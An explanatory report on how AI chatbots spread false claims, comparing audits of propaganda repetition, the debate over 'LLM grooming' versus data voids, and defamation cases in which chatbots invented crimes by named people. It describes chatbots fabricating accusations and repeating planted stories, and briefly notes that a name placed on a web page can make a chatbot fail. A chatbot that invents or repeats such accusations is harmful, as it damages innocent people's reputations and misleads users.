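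Chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Over the same period, the chatbots gained live web search, and the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The share of answers that debunked the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. If non-responses are left out, the false share rose much less, from about 26% to 35%.

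The rate also changes sharply from month to month. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a "fail rate" of 25% for July 2025, down from 40% in June. Later audits used ten false claims at a time, so one claim that every chatbot failed on would add ten percentage points. NewsGuard said June's rate was high partly because reliable information about breaking news was often scarce or late.

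The fail rate counts non-responses as failures, but when a smear is a few hours old, a chatbot's best answer may be that it can't find reliable reporting.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest here too, since it sells data that AI companies can use to avoid these errors. Microsoft licenses the data for uses that include Copilot.

### Whether planted stories or missing information is to blame

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. The network's roughly 150 websites republish Russian propaganda in tens of thousands of articles a week. NewsGuard concluded that its operators were trying to influence chatbots through LLM grooming, which means filling the web with false stories so that AI models learn them in training or find them in searches.

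Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence that this was working. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. A Pravda site was cited in 34 answers, but only four of those used the site to support the claim.

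Nearly all the Pravda citations came in response to narrow prompts about details that mainstream news had not covered. The researchers concluded that this gap in coverage, known as a data void, was the main cause, because planted stories that had shaped the chatbots should have turned up in answers to many kinds of question.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts and scoring rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation. Their own study drew its 416 answers from only 13 prompts, so it offers little evidence about other false stories. Gemini produced 14 of the 21 false answers, so the overall rate depends heavily on which chatbots the researchers chose.

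The two sides agree on more than their headlines suggest. Sadeghi also says that chatbots are reliable on well-covered events and fail where coverage is thin. She emphasizes the people who fill the gaps more. She notes that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same stories from other propaganda outlets. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids deliberately.

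The distinction nearly disappears for a fabricated accusation. A forger who invents a crime also creates the lack of information about it, even without thinking about chatbots. Of the causes, the missing information is the one the target can do something about.

Planted text may have more influence over the long term. UC San Diego describes research that found commercial models had memorised distinctive phrases from state-coordinated material, which suggests the material appeared repeatedly in their training data. A government can get models to memorise slogans by repeating them for a decade, but it can't do this with a video posted last week.

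### Tests in 2026

In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). In late April, NewsGuard tested the free version of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which repeated false pro-Kremlin claims 15% of the time, according to Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot*.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) gives the fullest account of a test that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July. They asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. An answer counted as a debunk only if it began with a correct answer or challenged the false premise, analysed the claim accurately and reached the right conclusion. About three-quarters of the answers met this standard.

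Chatbots also left the false story unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's mostly did not.

| Test | Questions | What counted as a bad result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, put to four chatbots repeatedly | Supporting the false claim | 5% |
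| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Neutral, leading and malicious prompts to ten chatbots | Repeating the false claim | 35% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Ten false claims, put to 11 chatbots | Repeating the false claim | More than 28% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 30 neutral or leading questions to six chatbots | Anything short of a clear debunk | About 25% |

The stories in NPR's test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, which gave reporters time to contradict many of them, unlike the day-old accusation against Talarico.

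A clear debunk is also a high standard. When asked about an invented report in a French magazine, Meta AI said the claim came from the magazine and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but don't help much when people have to scroll to reach them.

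Other tests check which sources chatbots cite, and their figures are more alarming. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a September audit by NewsGuard in which 48.2% of 168 answers about US elections cited a partisan site that looked like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. In FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), the transcript of a think-tank event, a researcher says that about one in five queries about the war in Ukraine returned citations of Russian state media, and that the share rose as the questions became more biased. A chatbot can cite a propaganda site in order to debunk it, so these figures measure exposure to bad sources, not how many answers were false.

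### Accusations that chatbots invent

Chatbots also make accusations that nobody planted, often by attaching someone else's crime to a person whose name appears near it. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions a court reporter whom a chatbot described as a criminal because it confused him with the cases he covered. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him as a prisoner serving a life sentence. The television series based on his story involves such a prisoner, so the system may have confused the two men.

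The Norwegian man in the ChatGPT case had never faced any accusation. He complained to OpenAI and received what noyb (2025) calls a "template-answer". The organisation then asked Norway's data protection authority to make OpenAI delete the false output, adjust the model and pay a fine. It also wanted OpenAI to temporarily restrict its use of his data and to tell everyone who had received the output. That correction would reach only the people who had seen the accusation. In November 2026, 20 months later, the case was still pending and the Irish regulator was handling it, according to noyb.

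The complaint made the false charge better known. The version noyb published removes the man's address but includes his name, his home town and the whole answer. An article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that noyb also gave journalists a screenshot. The man had feared that the story might leak into his community and that people would think there was "no smoke without fire".

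But the press presented him as the victim of a faulty chatbot, which fully explains where the accusation came from. Anyone who searches for his name can now find that explanation, along with the accusation. He chose that trade-off, and nobody has measured whether his neighbours think better or worse of him as a result.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, had more to lose by staying quiet. Google's AI Overviews displayed a claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. None of the four sources Google cited mentioned the company, according to PPC Land, a news site about digital advertising. Google's search box also suggested adding "lawsuit" to the company's name.

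Customers believed the accusation. One cancelled a $150,000 contract on 5 March 2025, and six days later a non-profit organisation dropped $174,044 worth of work. The company's lawyer had told potential customers that the claims were false, but they trusted what they found on Google. Competitors also brought up the accusation in sales meetings.

Google said it had "acted quickly to fix it", but in November 2025 a search for Wolf River's name and "complaint" still produced the false claim. Wolf River sued in state court, and Google tried to move the case to federal court. In January 2026 a judge ruled that Google had asked too late, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog.

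Suing gave the false claim more publicity, but the people who mattered most to the company were already seeing it. The lawsuit also gave the press a reason to publish the first prominent pages that contradicted Google. However, a search for "Wolf River lawsuit" now finds a real lawsuit, and a careless reader or AI summary could mix up who is suing whom.

Publicity was less useful to Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT falsely linked to financial wrongdoing. ChatGPT gave the false statement to one person, a journalist who didn't believe it. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him, partly because a statement isn't defamatory if its reader doesn't take it as fact. The lawsuit made the false claim widely known. A private letter to OpenAI would probably have done more for his reputation, though it would not have tested the law.

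Defendants may prefer to settle such cases. PPC Land reports that the activist who is suing Google over its Bard chatbot settled a similar case with Meta in August 2025, and that Meta took him on as an adviser. A settlement helps the person who sued but sets no legal precedent for other cases.

Complaining to the company doesn't always stop the false statements. In the Munich case, PPC Land reports, a search on 10 February 2026 produced much the same answer as before, even though the companies concerned had already sent Google a formal legal warning. The court's ruling in May allows fines of up to €250,000 for each violation (PPC Land, *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*). Google said it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*). Keene alleges that false statements about him continued until late September 2026, long after he had complained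 (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*).

One reason is that different searches produce different answers. Wolf River found several versions of the accusation, with different dates and details, depending on what it typed. If Google corrects the answer to one search, a customer who words the search differently may still see the accusation.

### Blocking a name

A company can avoid false statements about someone by stopping its chatbot from discussing that person. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. The names included those of an Australian mayor and an American law professor, and ChatGPT had earlier invented accusations against both.

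A block works at once and doesn't repeat the charge, but it has several costs:

- It affects everyone who has the same name.
- The chatbot can't tell a user that a video of the person is fake, or say anything about their work.
- Some users will take the error message as a sign that the person has something to hide.
- Anyone can put the name on a web page to make the chatbot fail when it reads that page.

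A crude filter that blocks only sentences connecting the person with the crime would also stop the chatbot from saying that the person is innocent. Microsoft took a narrower approach after NPR's test and stopped Bing from writing AI summaries for the failed searches that NPR reported, so users see only the ordinary links. For a new accusation, that is an improvement if at least one of the links contradicts it.

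### What companies publish about misuse

AI companies also report on people who misuse their tools. OpenAI's May 2024 report described five covert influence operations that had used its models and rated none of them above Category Two on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, who designed the scale, had joined the company. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a commercial operator had used Claude to run more than a hundred fake political personas, and that none of their posts had gone viral. Google's January 2025 report focused on what state-backed groups asked Gemini to do, such as research and translation, rather than on who saw the results.

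Alyukov and colleagues, citing Google and OpenAI, argue that hostile groups mostly use AI for routine tasks, such as writing phishing messages and malware, and that these uses may do more damage than propaganda.

The low ratings are reassuring, but the companies have an interest in them and can describe only the accounts they caught. They know what a user asked the model to write but not always where the text went. A forger who hired an actor or used another company's tool would not appear in the report. A low rating also means little for a smear aimed at one employer.

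Some reports repeat the material they expose. OpenAI illustrates its reports with screenshots of posts, which does little harm when the posts are political comments that hardly anyone read. In September 2024 Microsoft described a staged Storm-1516 video about Kamala Harris and named the offence it alleged. She was a presidential candidate and the video already had millions of views, so the report probably did little to spread the claim. If the target were a private person, a company could publish the accounts, the method and who was probably responsible, and leave out the target's name and the accusation.

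These reports don't cover the chatbots' own false accusations, and no company publishes how many users received one. Google told NPR that the test questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use. That may be true, but only Google has the data to show it. Alyukov and colleagues want companies to release combined figures on what people ask. These would show how often users check rumours about named people, without identifying the users.

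### Checking for an AI tool's mark

Companies can also help fact-checkers by marking what their tools produce. In October 2026, a video of a police officer freeing a bear cub from a motorway barrier spread on X. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) describes how a fact-checker uploaded a still from the video to OpenAI Verify, a public tool. Verify found SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind, which showed that someone had made the video with OpenAI's tools.

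A watermark is stronger evidence than a detector's score because the AI tool adds it. The detector that Lead Stories used rated the same video 92.7% likely to be AI-generated, but that is an estimate based on how the footage looks. A watermark also lets a fact-checker say that a video is fake without discussing its content, so the report need not repeat the accusation.

Finding no mark proves very little. Gemini can check for SynthID too, but it recognises only content made with Google's tools, so it would not have identified the bear video. Some AI tools add no mark, and copying or editing can remove one. A video made with a hired actor, as the Walz video probably was, would not have one.

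In a hypothetical example, a newsroom receives 100 genuine videos and 100 fakes, and a check finds marks on 30 of the fakes. Of the 170 unmarked videos, 70 are fake, or about 41%. Finding no mark lowers the chance that a video is fake only from 50% to 41%, so it isn't enough to call the video authentic.

A mark isn't conclusive either, because someone damaged by a genuine recording could run it through an AI editing tool and circulate the marked copy as proof that the original was fake. Fact-checkers should therefore look for the earliest available version before relying on a mark.

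### A rebuttal that people can find

A target may be right to avoid publicity and still need a page that contradicts the accusation. Most people who ask a chatbot about a particular accusation have already heard it, so a page they find by searching reaches few people who haven't. It therefore adds little to U in the break-even calculation.

A single page rebutting a false claim can make a difference to chatbots' answers, because chatbots search for such sources. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that the assistants it tested relied heavily on fact-checking sites. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR of cases in which a chatbot found and summarised the only debunk of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. Wack and other researchers found that including fact-checks in training data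 may greatly improve models' answers. None of this work tested a private person's rebuttal, which a chatbot might give less weight than a fact-checker's.

The page can use the same wording as a short public denial. Its title should match what people will search for, such as the target's name with "fake video", and it can identify the video by its date and the account that posted it. The statement should be in the same language as the smear and posted as ordinary text, because a search engine may not read text in a picture.

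The main risk is that a chatbot will mention the page to someone who asked only who the person is. For a little-known person, a rebuttal could become the first thing strangers learn about them. Chatbots that link people's names to crimes mentioned nearby might even misread the rebuttal, which is another reason to describe the charge in general terms.

A private target could therefore write the page but wait to publish it while checking what search engines and chatbots return. Asking a chatbot once isn't enough, since Gemini's answers to the same prompt differed 17% of the time in Alyukov and colleagues' audit. If a chatbot repeats the accusation, the target can publish the page and send the company the link and the exact question that produced the false answer.
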